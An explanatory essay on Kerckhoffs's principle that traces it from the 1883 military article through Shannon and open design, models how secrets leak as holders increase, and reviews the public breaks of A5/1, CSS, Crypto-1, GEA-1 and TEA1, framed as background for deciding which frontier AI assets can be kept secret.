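# Kerckhoffs's principle and which parts of frontier AI must be kept secret

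## What did Kerckhoffs say, and why?

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows its whole design and only the key is secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it in *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in a French military journal, as advice to an army that had lost a war twelve years earlier. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, should be treated as public knowledge. Cryptographers call the opposite policy, relying on attackers not knowing the design, security through obscurity.

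Engineers have since applied the rule beyond ciphers to computer systems in general. It is also relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), whose developers hold many secrets and cannot guard them all equally well. Kerckhoffs's reasons are more useful there than the rule itself, because they mostly concern what happens to a secret that a large organisation must share among its members.

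### A cipher, its design and its key

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into one that outsiders cannot read, and for turning it back again. One of the oldest kinds is the transposition, which keeps the letters of the message and changes their order. Suppose an officer wants to send BRIDGE IS DOWN. He writes it into a grid, four letters to a row:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
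| B | R | I | D |
| G | E | I | S |
| D | O | W | N |

Then he copies out the columns in an order he has agreed with the receiver: 3, 1, 4, 2. The result is IIW BGD DSN REO. The receiver splits the twelve letters into four groups of three, puts each group back in its column and reads across the rows.

The design, which the army could print in a manual, is to write the message in rows and read it out in columns. The key is the column order, 3-1-4-2. Nobody has to carry the key on paper, because it can be derived from a word. Kerckhoffs describes a common method, which replaces each letter with its alphabetical rank among the letters of the word, so that LAMB gives 3-1-4-2. If the enemy learns the word, the two officers can switch to COAL, which gives 2-4-1-3, without changing the manual. The same message then goes out as REO DSN BGD IIW.

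Four columns allow only 24 orders, so anyone could break this cipher in a few minutes by trying them all. Kerckhoffs's own example has eleven columns, which allow almost 40 million orders, but he shows that an analyst who suspects the method need not try them all. The analyst counts 55 letters in the intercepted message and factors 55 as 5 × 11, which gives the shape of the grid. In French a *q* is always followed by a *u*, so a single *q* is enough to show which columns belong side by side. The analyst finds the rest by trial and error. A secret key is therefore not enough to make a cipher with a public method secure, and this cipher fails the test that Kerckhoffs's principle sets.

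### The army Kerckhoffs wrote for

Kerckhoffs was born in the Netherlands and taught German at a Paris business school. Guillot (2013) notes in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* that how he came to cryptography is obscure, but the telegraph had clearly made the subject urgent. Since the Renaissance, messengers had carried enciphered letters between princes and ambassadors. The telegraph replaced these occasional letters with a network that people at many levels of an army used every day, so armies now had to protect a whole system of communication rather than single messages.

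The French army had not caught up. With rare exceptions, only its commanders-in-chief used ciphers. General Lewal, a tactician whom Kerckhoffs quotes with approval, wanted to equip every general, every head of a regiment or service and every commander of a column or post, in peace as well as in war. Kerckhoffs collected stories of what the lack of a good system could cost. In 1814, when Napoleon tried to call in his garrisons, his staff sent the orders in plain French and the enemy captured most of them. In Spain somebody stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. At the war ministry itself, an officer without the key broke a military attaché's ciphered dispatch in a few hours, on a Sunday when the head of the cipher office was away. (The officer was the minister's son, so no harm came of it.)

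The army's standard tool was the codebook, a dictionary that assigns a number to each word or phrase. Guillot describes a commercial example from 1868 that lists words alphabetically and numbers them from 0 to 99 on each page, so four digits giving the page and position stand for one word. When an army relies on a confidential codebook, the book itself is the secret. Every correspondent needs a copy, and once the enemy obtains one, the book protects nothing.

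### Six requirements

Kerckhoffs begins his proposals with a distinction. A cipher for a brief exchange of letters between a few isolated people is one thing, and many ingenious schemes will do for it. A method that is to govern the correspondence of an army's commanders for an unlimited time is another. Commanders cannot alter their arrangements whenever they please, and they must never carry any object or paper that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch. For this harder case he sets six requirements:

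1. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use in the conditions of war, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

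The second requirement on Kerckhoffs's list is now called "Kerckhoffs's principle." Kerckhoffs writes that everyone accepted the last three requirements and that the dispute was over the first three. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that the first three have lasted, while computers have made the last three largely irrelevant.

### Why the system must not require secrecy

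Kerckhoffs thought the main defect of all the cipher systems of his day was their need for secrecy. He used "secret" to mean the material part of a system, such as the tables, codebooks or mechanical devices needed to apply it, and he expressly excluded the key.

Every officer who is to write or read ciphered messages needs the material part of the system, and people lose papers in battle. If the system is safe only while no enemy has seen its tables, any battle involving one holder of the secret can compromise it for all the others. Kerckhoffs stresses that one need not doubt the honesty of clerks and subordinates to see this danger. An army with such a system has little choice but to give it to very few people. The need for secrecy therefore confines ciphers to the commanders-in-chief, leaving out the officers whom Lewal wanted to equip.

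Kerckhoffs thought this alone was enough to condemn the codebook. He applied the same standard to a device he admired, the turning grille, a metal plate with nine windows that lies over a square of 36 cells. The sender writes nine letters through the windows, gives the plate a quarter turn, writes nine more, and so on until the square is full. An Austrian colonel, Fleissner, had recently improved the grille so much that Kerckhoffs conceded it seemed indecipherable. He still rejected it for use in war, mainly because it requires secrecy. The plate serves as the key, but an officer has to carry it, and anyone who takes it from him can read the messages. Resistance to analysis and independence from secrecy are therefore separate requirements.

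Many officers share the key too, so the same argument could apply to it. Kerckhoffs does not put the objection in this form, but his requirements contain most of an answer. An officer memorises the key, so capturing his satchel does not reveal it. If the key leaks anyway, the army can agree on a new one without changing its manuals or training. This answer is only partial, because prisoners can talk and Kerckhoffs himself put limited trust in replacing keys.

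Kerckhoffs gave this warning in reply to officers who thought a field cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders go stale quickly and an army can always change its key. He called this plausible but false. The commander of a besieged town may send the relieving army information that matters for much longer than a day. Worse, an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every later message in the same key. Kerckhoffs agreed that an army must be able to change its key, but he called this "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, and thought it wrong to count on it amid the accidents of a long campaign. Changing the key helps when something goes wrong, but it does not excuse a weak cipher. In the 1883 text, his opponents are the ones who weigh the time it takes to break a message against how long it must stay secret. Guillot attributes this reasoning to Kerckhoffs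 and says the secret often lasts no more than a day on campaign.

Kerckhoffs conceded that no system can be mathematically indecipherable if the enemy may know all of it, but he wrote that one can perfectly well construct systems that are indecipherable in practice. He asserted this more than he proved it, and he made the task look difficult by easily discrediting most of the known ciphers in the same article.

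Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to go further than designing ciphers that could survive capture. It should give up secret methods altogether and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, cadets could share with anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. One reason was that officers who had never studied codebreaking made mistakes that gave away the key of even the best cipher, and he thought only open teaching would prevent this. He pointed out that German military schools already taught officers the theory of deciphering. According to Guillot, Kerckhoffs's article contributed strongly to a revival of the subject in France, where 24 works on cryptology appeared between 1883 and 1914, compared with six in Germany. These counts are weak evidence that French ciphers got better, but they do suggest that open discussion had taken hold.

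### From ciphers to computer systems

Kerckhoffs based his argument on the habits of armies, and in 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same assumption into a mathematical theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Shannon defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability of being chosen. The key is the index i that picks one of them, and the chosen transformation turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. The four-column cipher above has 24 transformations, and the key LAMB selects one. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities but not i. Later writers shortened this to "the enemy knows the system" and called it Shannon's maxim.

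Under this definition, a method that relies on a hidden design alone, with no key to vary, is a system with one possible key. Shannon assigns such a system no secrecy, because the enemy then has the same information as the intended reader.

Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. One of his replies is that the theory can treat the choice of system as part of the key. If an enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type is one more thing to guess. Hiding the type adds less secrecy than making the key slightly longer. If the three types are equally likely and have the same number of keys, hiding the type multiplies the possibilities by three, whereas adding a twelfth column to Kerckhoffs's eleven-column transposition multiplies them by twelve. Shannon's other reply is closer to Kerckhoffs. The assumption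 that the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since one must expect the enemy to find out any system eventually, even an entirely new one.

Shannon's work also shows that Kerckhoffs was right to settle for practical rather than mathematical security for an army in the field. Perfect secrecy, in which an intercepted cryptogram doesn't change the enemy's estimate of how likely each possible message is, is possible even when the enemy knows the system. But it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a continuing correspondence uses up key as fast as it produces text, and no officer could memorise that much key. With a short key, a long enough cryptogram normally has only one plausible solution. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout, Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of English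 leave essentially one solution.

In *On Distributed Communications*, Paul Baran (1964), an engineer at the American research institute RAND, proposed a digital network for military traffic and devoted the ninth of eleven memoranda to its security. He doubted the usual practice of treating every cleared person as trustworthy and every uncleared one as a potential spy. Unlike Kerckhoffs's argument, which did not depend on traitors, Baran's design assumes there are spies inside the protected circle and aims to make what they can obtain excessively expensive.

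The memorandum includes a chapter titled "The Paradox of the Secrecy About Secrecy", according to the table of contents in *Baran on Net Security* (Young, 1996). *voice from the past* (1998), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces the chapter's central argument that without "widespread scrutiny" by clever people of diverse interests, designers are more likely to overlook a weakness, so frank and open discussion was to the American side's advantage. Unlike the argument about captured codebooks, this one applies even if an army could keep its design secret for ever, because secrecy would leave faults undiscovered. In the closing summary of the series *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) acknowledged among his network's disadvantages that no specialists in secrecy had yet reviewed its protective features, and that his analysis used only the open literature "plus a little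 common sense".

By the 1970s, many people shared the same large computers and often needed to keep other users from reading or altering their files. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out principles for designing such protection. One of them, open design, is Kerckhoffs's rule in general form. It says that a protection mechanism should depend on attackers lacking specific keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on their not knowing how the mechanism works. When the mechanism is separate from the keys, outside reviewers can study it without learning anything that would let them in, so Baran's scrutiny does not weaken security.

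### Weights, insights and compute

An AI developer might want to keep several kinds of things secret. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as a file; anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. An algorithmic insight, or training method in plain speech, is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A thief can copy a file or learn a method, but anyone who wants compute needs access to chips.

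## What makes a secret safe to rely on?

Whether model weights or training methods can serve as a key depends on whether they have the six properties that make a key a good secret. A key can be separated from the design, few parties need to hold it, it is easy to replace, it is hard to guess or rediscover, using it does not reveal it, and an attacker cannot succeed without it. A secret that lacks even one of these properties can fail. Some of them are already in Kerckhoffs's requirements, and the others come from considering how else an enemy might get past a secret.

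### Separable from the design

CRE's *NIST Releases SP 800-57, Part 1, Rev. 3* reprints a passage in which NIST, the American standards agency, compares a cryptographic key to the combination of a safe. Even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows its combination. But the maker can publish drawings of the lock, sell thousands of the same model and train locksmiths to repair it without revealing the combination of any particular safe, so owners of identical safes cannot open each other's.

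Suppose the maker saves money by replacing the dial with a catch hidden under the base. The catch is part of the design, so the maker cannot explain the safe to a repairer or an insurer without revealing the secret, and a burglar who buys one safe learns how to open all of them. The maker also cannot ask outsiders to look for faults without letting more people learn about the catch.

### Needed by few holders

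Kerckhoffs argued that a secret in many hands will come out, and a simple model quantifies this. Suppose a secret has n holders, meaning people or machines with access to it, and each independently leaks it with probability p in any one year. Each holder gets through a year without leaking with probability 1 − p, so the secret survives one year with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and t years with probability (1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

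Only the product of n and t matters, so ten people who keep a secret for ten years run the same risk as a hundred people who keep it for one. The half-life, meaning the time after which the chance of survival has fallen to 50%, is roughly 0.69 ÷ (n × p) years. With p at 0.5%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the model gives these results:

| Holders | Chance of surviving one year | Chance of surviving five years | Half-life |
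|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 98% | 138 years |
| 10 | 95% | 78% | 14 years |
| 100 | 61% | 8% | 17 months |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | about 1 in 77 billion | 7 weeks |

None of these people is especially careless. Someone with a 0.5% chance of leaking each year has about a four-in-five chance of getting through a forty-year career without a leak. The secret with a thousand holders fails because so many people hold it. To give it the same half-life as the secret with ten, the organisation would have to make each holder a hundred times less likely to leak each year.

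The number of people who could leak a secret includes everyone who has ever learned it, because people who leave the team still know it. If a team of ten replaces two members a year, twenty people know the secret after five years. The chance that it stays secret that long is about 69%, compared with 78% if the team never changes.

### An estimate from exposed conspiracies

Real values of p are hard to find. In the best-known attempt to estimate it, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out long ago. He based his estimate on three conspiracies that did come out: the National Security Agency (NSA) mass surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which American public health doctors observed men with syphilis and withheld treatment; and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence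 at the FBI.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the story broke, and he solved for p. He deliberately used high headcounts, such as the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 for PRISM. Spreading one leak over more people lowers the estimated chance that any one of them leaks, so he treats the results as lower bounds. Using the lowest result, he calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 could do so for ten.

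The highest estimate is sixty times the lowest. In the simple model above, a secret with a thousand holders has a half-life of about 170 years at the lowest estimate and less than three years at the highest.

Grimes's formula also differs from the simple model when the group is very large. He uses 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, as the average number of exposures per year, so that average can never exceed one, however many people know. For a moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, he therefore gets 3.7 years until exposure is 95% certain, while the simple model with the same p gives 1.8 years. At his low value of p, the two models nearly agree for groups of a few thousand or fewer.

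The paper also contained a mistake. Grimes let the number of conspirators shrink as they died, but he applied the rate of exposure at the end of each period to the whole period. In one of his graphs, the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed conspiracy stays exposed. A reader pointed this out three days after publication (nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website). Five weeks after the original paper, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as it changes, so the curves only rise. His conclusions stood because they had assumed a constant number of conspirators.

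The data are a bigger problem than the algebra. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the headcounts are guesswork and that PRISM may have involved only hundreds of people, or even tens. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a value of p a hundred times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the true p may instead be lower, because all three conspiracies were exposed and nobody can count those that are still secret. Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee doctors were deceiving their patients from the start of the study in 1932, so the deception lasted forty years rather than twenty-five. That alone cuts the Tuskegee estimate by more than a third. Tuskegee is an odd case to learn from anyway, since the doctors published their findings in medical journals throughout.

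Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so Grimes's estimate of p is too unreliable to use for planning. The direction of the effect is better supported. Even Hagen, who rejects nearly everything else in the paper, accepts that more potential leakers make exposure more likely, all else being equal.

### Where leak models go wrong

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, states that the model treats leaks as independent and the process as memoryless, meaning that a secret that has lasted twenty years is as likely to come out next year as a new one. Leaks are seldom independent in practice, because the people who hold a secret share offices, file servers and grievances.

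Suppose a thousand employees can open a document on one server, and the only danger is a break-in to that server, which has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Each employee's access then carries a 0.5% risk, just as in the table, but the document has a 99.5% chance of staying secret for the year instead of 0.7%, because all thousand risks are the same break-in. Shared risks also limit how much an organisation gains by reducing the number of holders. If the server had a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the document would have at most about a 90% chance of staying secret for five years, even if only one very trustworthy person could open it.

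Some holders are also more likely to leak than others. If nine out of ten people would never leak and the tenth has a 5% chance of leaking each year, the average is 0.5%, and the secret has about a 77% chance of surviving five years, almost the same as in the table. But all of the risk comes from the tenth person, so withdrawing anyone else's access would achieve nothing. A headcount gives a fair estimate of the risk here, but it doesn't show whose access to withdraw.

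Finally, a leak may not reach anyone who can use it. Hagen recalls that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013. A leak ends a conspiracy only when the public believes it, which often takes time, whereas someone who steals a key only has to try it. The thief also has every reason to keep quiet, so the most harmful thefts may never appear in any list of exposed secrets. Conspiracies are therefore a poor guide to how long technical secrets last, and it is hard to say whether they lead us to overestimate or underestimate it.

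### Cheap to replace

Replacing a key regularly limits how much each leak exposes, though it does not make leaks rarer. Ten holders who change their key every year still have a 22% chance of leaking at least one key within five years, but a thief who gets one of those keys can read a year of messages instead of five. With a thousand holders, a key used for a year is almost certain to leak, while a key used for a week has about a 9% chance of leaking in that time.

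Organisations that manage keys therefore replace them on a schedule. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft of the American guidance, suggests one to two years for most kinds of key. A key that encrypts heavy traffic on a communications link should last about a day or a week, and some keys serve for a single transaction. With a fixed schedule, a stolen key expires even if its owner never notices the theft. Keys for stored data are harder to replace because the data have to stay readable for years, so NIST instead limits how much data each key encrypts. One key might encrypt no more than a single file or disk sector.

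Replacing a design is harder. If a manufacturer had sold ten million car locks that were secure only while their algorithm was secret, and someone published it, the manufacturer would have to devise and test a new algorithm, make new chips and persuade ten million owners to visit a garage. At $50 each, the visits would cost $500 million. The work would take years, each car would be vulnerable until its lock was updated, and the company would end up depending on another secret of the same kind. If each lock had its own key and a public algorithm, a thief who extracted one key could steal one car, and its owner would need one new key.

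Keys are easy to replace only if the designer has made them so. A manufacturer that burns the key permanently into a chip has to replace the chip, which leaves it in the same position as the company with the secret algorithm. Changing the key also doesn't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, because anyone who obtains the old key can still read them.

### Costly to guess or rediscover

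An attacker who cannot steal a key can try to guess it. A key of k bits is a string of k digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2ᵏ possible keys. If the owner chose the key at random, an attacker who tries the possible keys one by one will need about 2ᵏ⁻¹ guesses on average, and each extra bit doubles that number.

How long this takes depends on the rate of trials, and a machine from 1998 gives a convenient one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties organisation, built it to show that the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), with its 56-bit key, was too weak. It tried just over 88 billion keys a second. At that rate the averages are:

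| Key length | Average number of trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2³⁹, or about 550 billion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁵, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 days |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

Any single search can be shorter or longer than average. EFF's machine found its key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. A network of volunteers had broken another DES key the year before, after trying 51.8% of the keys, according to a history of such searches by the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton.

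Guessing a key gets cheaper every year. When the government proposed DES in 1975, Diffie (1998) recalls, he first thought a machine able to break it in a week would cost $650 million. He and his colleague Martin Hellman soon revised the estimate to $20 million for a machine that could break it in a day. EFF built its machine for less than $250,000. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers on the internet together tested 245 billion keys a second and found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

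A designer can allow for this trend by adding bits to the key. About twenty extra bits are enough to offset a machine that is a million times faster. A billion machines, each a thousand times faster than EFF's, would still need about 60 million years on average to find a 128-bit key.

The calculation fails if the owner did not choose the key at random or if a design flaw lets the attacker skip most of the list. Security depends on the effective key length, the number of bits an attacker must actually search. Kerckhoffs's eleven-column transposition has almost 40 million possible column orders, or about 25 bits. If officers always derive the order from a word, and the enemy has a list of the 10,000 words they are likely to pick, the effective length is at most about 13 bits.

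Rediscovery is a different danger, and adding bits does not help against it. A random key is not a fact about nature, so research cannot lead to it. In a good cipher, a guess with 127 of the 128 bits right looks as wrong as any other, so an attacker cannot tell when a guess is close. But a chemist looking for the recipe for a strong glue can test a mixture, see that it holds a little better than the last one, and continue from there. The chemist may also know that a competitor has succeeded, and therefore that a solution exists. Others can discover a secret like this even if its only holder never reveals it.

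### Not revealed by use

A visitor who speaks a password to a sentry also reveals it to anyone within earshot. A bank can reduce this risk a little by asking callers for only two digits of a six-digit code, so that an eavesdropper needs at least three calls to collect all six. Using either secret still reveals some or all of it, so its owner has to replace it before an eavesdropper has heard enough to use it.

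Cryptographers expect a key to stay secret through any practical amount of use. They test a cipher against an imaginary attacker who first has only intercepted messages, then has messages together with their plain text, and finally can choose any text and see it encrypted. In all of these cases, a modern cipher should leave the attacker no better option than trying keys. Kerckhoffs's transposition fails at the first stage, because a single message of 55 letters can reveal the column order.

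Even a sound cipher can leak its key through the device that runs it. The time the device takes to encrypt a message, or the electrical noise it makes, may depend on the key, so an attacker who can measure either may work out the key.

Some owners cannot avoid exposing their secret, because they sell products made with it. The company with the glue recipe may keep the only copy in a vault, but a rival with a laboratory can buy the glue and analyze it. Each sale gives the rival another chance to learn the recipe, however secure the vault is.

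### Necessary to the attacker

Suppose a company encrypts its engineering drawings with a 128-bit key. A competitor has no hope of finding the key by searching for it, but it could bribe an engineer for $1 million or pay a burglar $50,000 to photograph the drawings on somebody's desk. The competitor will hire the burglar, and using a 256-bit key would not make the burglary more expensive.

In general, if obtaining the secret costs an attacker A and the cheapest way around it costs B, the attacker pays whichever is smaller, so spending money to raise A is worthwhile only until A reaches B. After that, the owner should either raise B or stop.

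A cipher key does well on this test only in a narrow sense. An intercepted message is useless without the key, but an attacker could also get the plain text from the sender or the receiver. The result also depends on what the attacker wants. An enemy who wants to know where an army will cross a river tomorrow needs that message or someone who has read it, whereas a competitor who wants a better glue doesn't need the company's drawings if its own chemists can make one.

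### Few bits and few holders

The safety of a cryptographic key has little to do with its size, so making another secret smaller won't necessarily make it easier to protect. A key can be kept safe because a machine can generate it at random, store it in a chip, use it and erase it without any person needing to know it. If a hundred employees had to memorise a 128-bit key, which is only sixteen bytes long, it would be no safer than any other secret with a hundred holders.

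An idea can be just as small and much harder to contain. "Write the message in rows and read it out in columns" fully describes the transposition cipher. An officer who uses the method by hand has to understand it, and he still knows it when he moves to his next post. His superiors can change his key, but they cannot make him forget the method. He can pass it on in a sentence without carrying anything out of the building, so here the secret's small size makes it easier to leak.

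To reduce what it must keep secret, an organisation therefore needs fewer secrets and fewer holders. Encryption can help with both. A company with a thousand confidential files can encrypt them all and store the encrypted copies on ordinary servers. The people who run the servers and make the backups can then handle the files without becoming holders of the secrets, and the company has to keep only one short key from them instead of a thousand files.

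Encrypting a thousand files with one key makes that key worth stealing, because whoever gets it can read them all. A common compromise is to give each file its own key and encrypt those keys with a few others. NIST advises limiting how many keys any one key protects, for the same reason that it limits how much data one key should encrypt.

Machines count as holders too. A key on a thousand servers has a thousand holders, plus any administrators who can read the servers' memory, even if nobody has ever looked at the key. Encrypting a file removes only the holders who store or carry it. The engineers who work on the file still have to see it in plain text, and they will remember some of what they read.

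## What happened to ciphers whose designs were kept secret?

A manufacturer that builds a secret cipher into a phone, a card or a radio gives every customer a copy of the design. One such design has been in more than a billion devices. Manufacturers relied mostly on the hardware to keep the designs secret, since a chip's owner cannot easily read what is inside.

Five examples illustrate what happened to ciphers whose designs were kept secret. A5/1 encrypted calls between GSM mobile phones and the network. The film industry used the Content Scramble System (CSS) to protect DVDs against copying. Crypto-1 protected Mifare Classic, a contactless card used as a bus ticket in some cities and a door key in many offices. GEA-1 encrypted early mobile internet connections. TEA1 is one of the four original ciphers of TETRA, a European radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies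 use around the world.

| Design | In use from | How and when it came out | Years secret | Stated key | Effective key | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 1991 | Partial leak, 1994; full design from a phone, 1999 | 8 | 64 bits | 54 bits | About 130 million customers in Europe |
| CSS | 1996 | From a software player, 1999 | 3 | 40 bits | About 25 bits | Roughly 5 million players in the US |
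| Crypto-1 | 1994 | From photographs of the chip, 2008 | 14 | 48 bits | Below 48 bits | Over a billion cards |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | Partial reverse engineering, 2011; anonymous source, 2021 | 23 | 64 bits | 40 bits | No reliable count |
| TEA1 | 1995 | From a radio, 2023 | 28 | 80 bits | 32 bits | Millions of TETRA radios, across all its ciphers |

The years of secrecy are counted from first commercial use (for GEA-1 and TEA1, from the year of the specification) to the first full account by outsiders. The median is 14 years. The most capable attackers may have obtained a design before the public did, so these figures are upper limits on how long it stayed secret from them. In *All cops are broadcasting*, the paper that exposed TEA1, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) think it likely that hostile states already had the specification.

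### How the designs came out

The general design of the GSM cipher A5/1 leaked in 1994. *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000) reports that Marc Briceno worked out the exact design from an ordinary GSM telephone in 1999, and that the GSM organisation confirmed his version was correct.

CSS came out the same year. Each DVD has its own key, and the disc stores about 400 copies of that key, each encrypted with a different player key. If a player key leaked, the licensing body could omit the copy encrypted with it from future discs. Xing, a company that sold DVD software for personal computers, failed to hide its player key properly. A small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, reverse-engineered the program and released DeCSS, which unscrambled discs without a licence.

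Crypto-1 looked like a harder target because it existed only as circuits, with no software to take apart. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, dissolved the plastic card in acetone, polished the chip down layer by layer and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip has several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types. The team wrote software that found every gate of a given type from one example, which took less than ten minutes for the whole chip. They then traced by hand the wiring of the corner that held the cipher, and worked out the remaining gates by observing the communication between a card and a reader. They first announced their results at a hacker congress on 28 December 2007, according to *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008).

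Karsten Nohl, who had led the work on Mifare, and Luca Melette described the general structure of GEA-1 in 2011. An anonymous source later gave the full design to Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, who checked that it worked with commercial phones and published it in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021).

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), the body behind TETRA, took more formal precautions. It released the ciphers only to approved manufacturers, which it registered, bound with non-disclosure agreements and required to build defences against reverse engineering into their radios. Meijer and colleagues bought a Motorola radio and found a flaw that let them run their own code on it, but the ciphers were stored encrypted in a protected part of the chip. They worked out the key by measuring how long the chip took to decrypt data, then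 recovered three of the ciphers, TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3. They point out that ETSI's contracts probably hampered academics more than criminals or spies, who are willing to break a licence.

### What the secrecy hid

The designers of at least two of the five ciphers seem to have weakened them on purpose, to satisfy export controls.

GEA-1 scrambles a 64-bit key and feeds the result into three registers, short rows of bits that the cipher steps forward to produce its output. Two of these registers together hold 64 bits, so they should have nearly 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but Beierle and colleagues found that they have only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can therefore deal with these two registers separately from the third and skip all but one in 16 million of the possible keys. To test whether this could be an accident, the team replaced the wiring of the two registers with random wiring of the same kind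 a million times, and never came close to so large a loss of starting states. The designers' 1998 report lists exportability among the requirements, and in the same year France exempted ciphers from some of its controls if an attacker could search all their keys in 2⁴⁰ trials. The weakness is hard to explain unless it was deliberate, though none of this proves that it was.

TEA1 is cruder. It immediately compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which makes the search for the key about 280 trillion times shorter. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the cipher could not have been exported from Europe with 80 bits of real strength, but he objected to the word "backdoor". An ETSI spokeswoman added that the manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have told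 their customers.

Against anyone who knew the design, 32 bits would not have been enough even 25 years earlier, although Murgatroyd supposed they would. Biryukov and colleagues assumed in 2000 that a standard PC could test ten million guesses a second, which is fast enough to try all 2³² keys in about seven minutes. TEA1 was secure in the 1990s only as long as attackers did not know about the compression, and Kerckhoffs warned against relying on that kind of secrecy.

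Briceno found that in every version of A5/1 in service, ten of the 64 key bits were always zero. CSS used a short key, and within weeks of DeCSS's release Frank Stevenson showed that about 2²⁵ trials would recover a disc's key without any player key. This made the scheme for revoking leaked player keys useless.

Crypto-1's designers had to fit a cipher onto a very cheap chip. Its cryptography takes up about 400 gates, while the smallest version of the modern standard cipher known in 2008 needed 3,400. But the limit on size does not explain all the faults that Nohl and colleagues found. The card's random numbers depend only on how long it has been switched on, because the generator resets to the same state each time the card powers up. This reset takes extra circuitry and makes the numbers worse. An attacker could prepare tables in advance and then find a card's key in minutes. Outside reviewers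 would probably have caught this, which is consistent with Baran's argument for open discussion. The designers of GEA-1 and TEA1, by contrast, presumably already knew about the weakness in their ciphers, and secrecy mainly kept it from the customers.

TETRA radio also provided some evidence in favour of secret design. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in the keystream generators of TEA3 or of TEA2, which ETSI reserved for European emergency services. TEA3 includes an odd component that worried them, but the cryptographer Gregor Leander told Zetter that his team could not see how to exploit it.

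### What replacement took

None of the five owners could replace a broken design quickly. In 2002 GSM got A5/3, a stronger cipher with a public design, but operators had to upgrade their base stations and wait for customers to buy new phones. Deutsche Telekom was still converting its German network at the end of 2013, fourteen years after Briceno's work.

Nobody could replace CSS, because new discs had to play on old machines. The film industry waited for the next generation of discs, which in 2006 introduced a system based on a published cipher. Hackers soon extracted keys from software players again. This time the licensing body could revoke the keys and issue new ones, though hackers found some of those too. The public design made recovery possible, but keys stored on customers' own computers were still hard to keep secret.

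For Mifare Classic, the cost was mostly that of replacing the cards. The card sold for about €0.50 in small quantities, and cards with established ciphers cost at least twice as much. At those prices, replacing a billion cards would have cost at least €1 billion, not counting changes to readers and turnstiles. London's transport authority switched to a different chip for new cards from about 2010. Nohl and colleagues thought designers could have done better on the same budget, and they mention a small public cipher that takes about twice the space of Crypto-1, the card's secret cipher. The public cipher first appeared in 1994, too late for the original card but before most of the billion cards were made.

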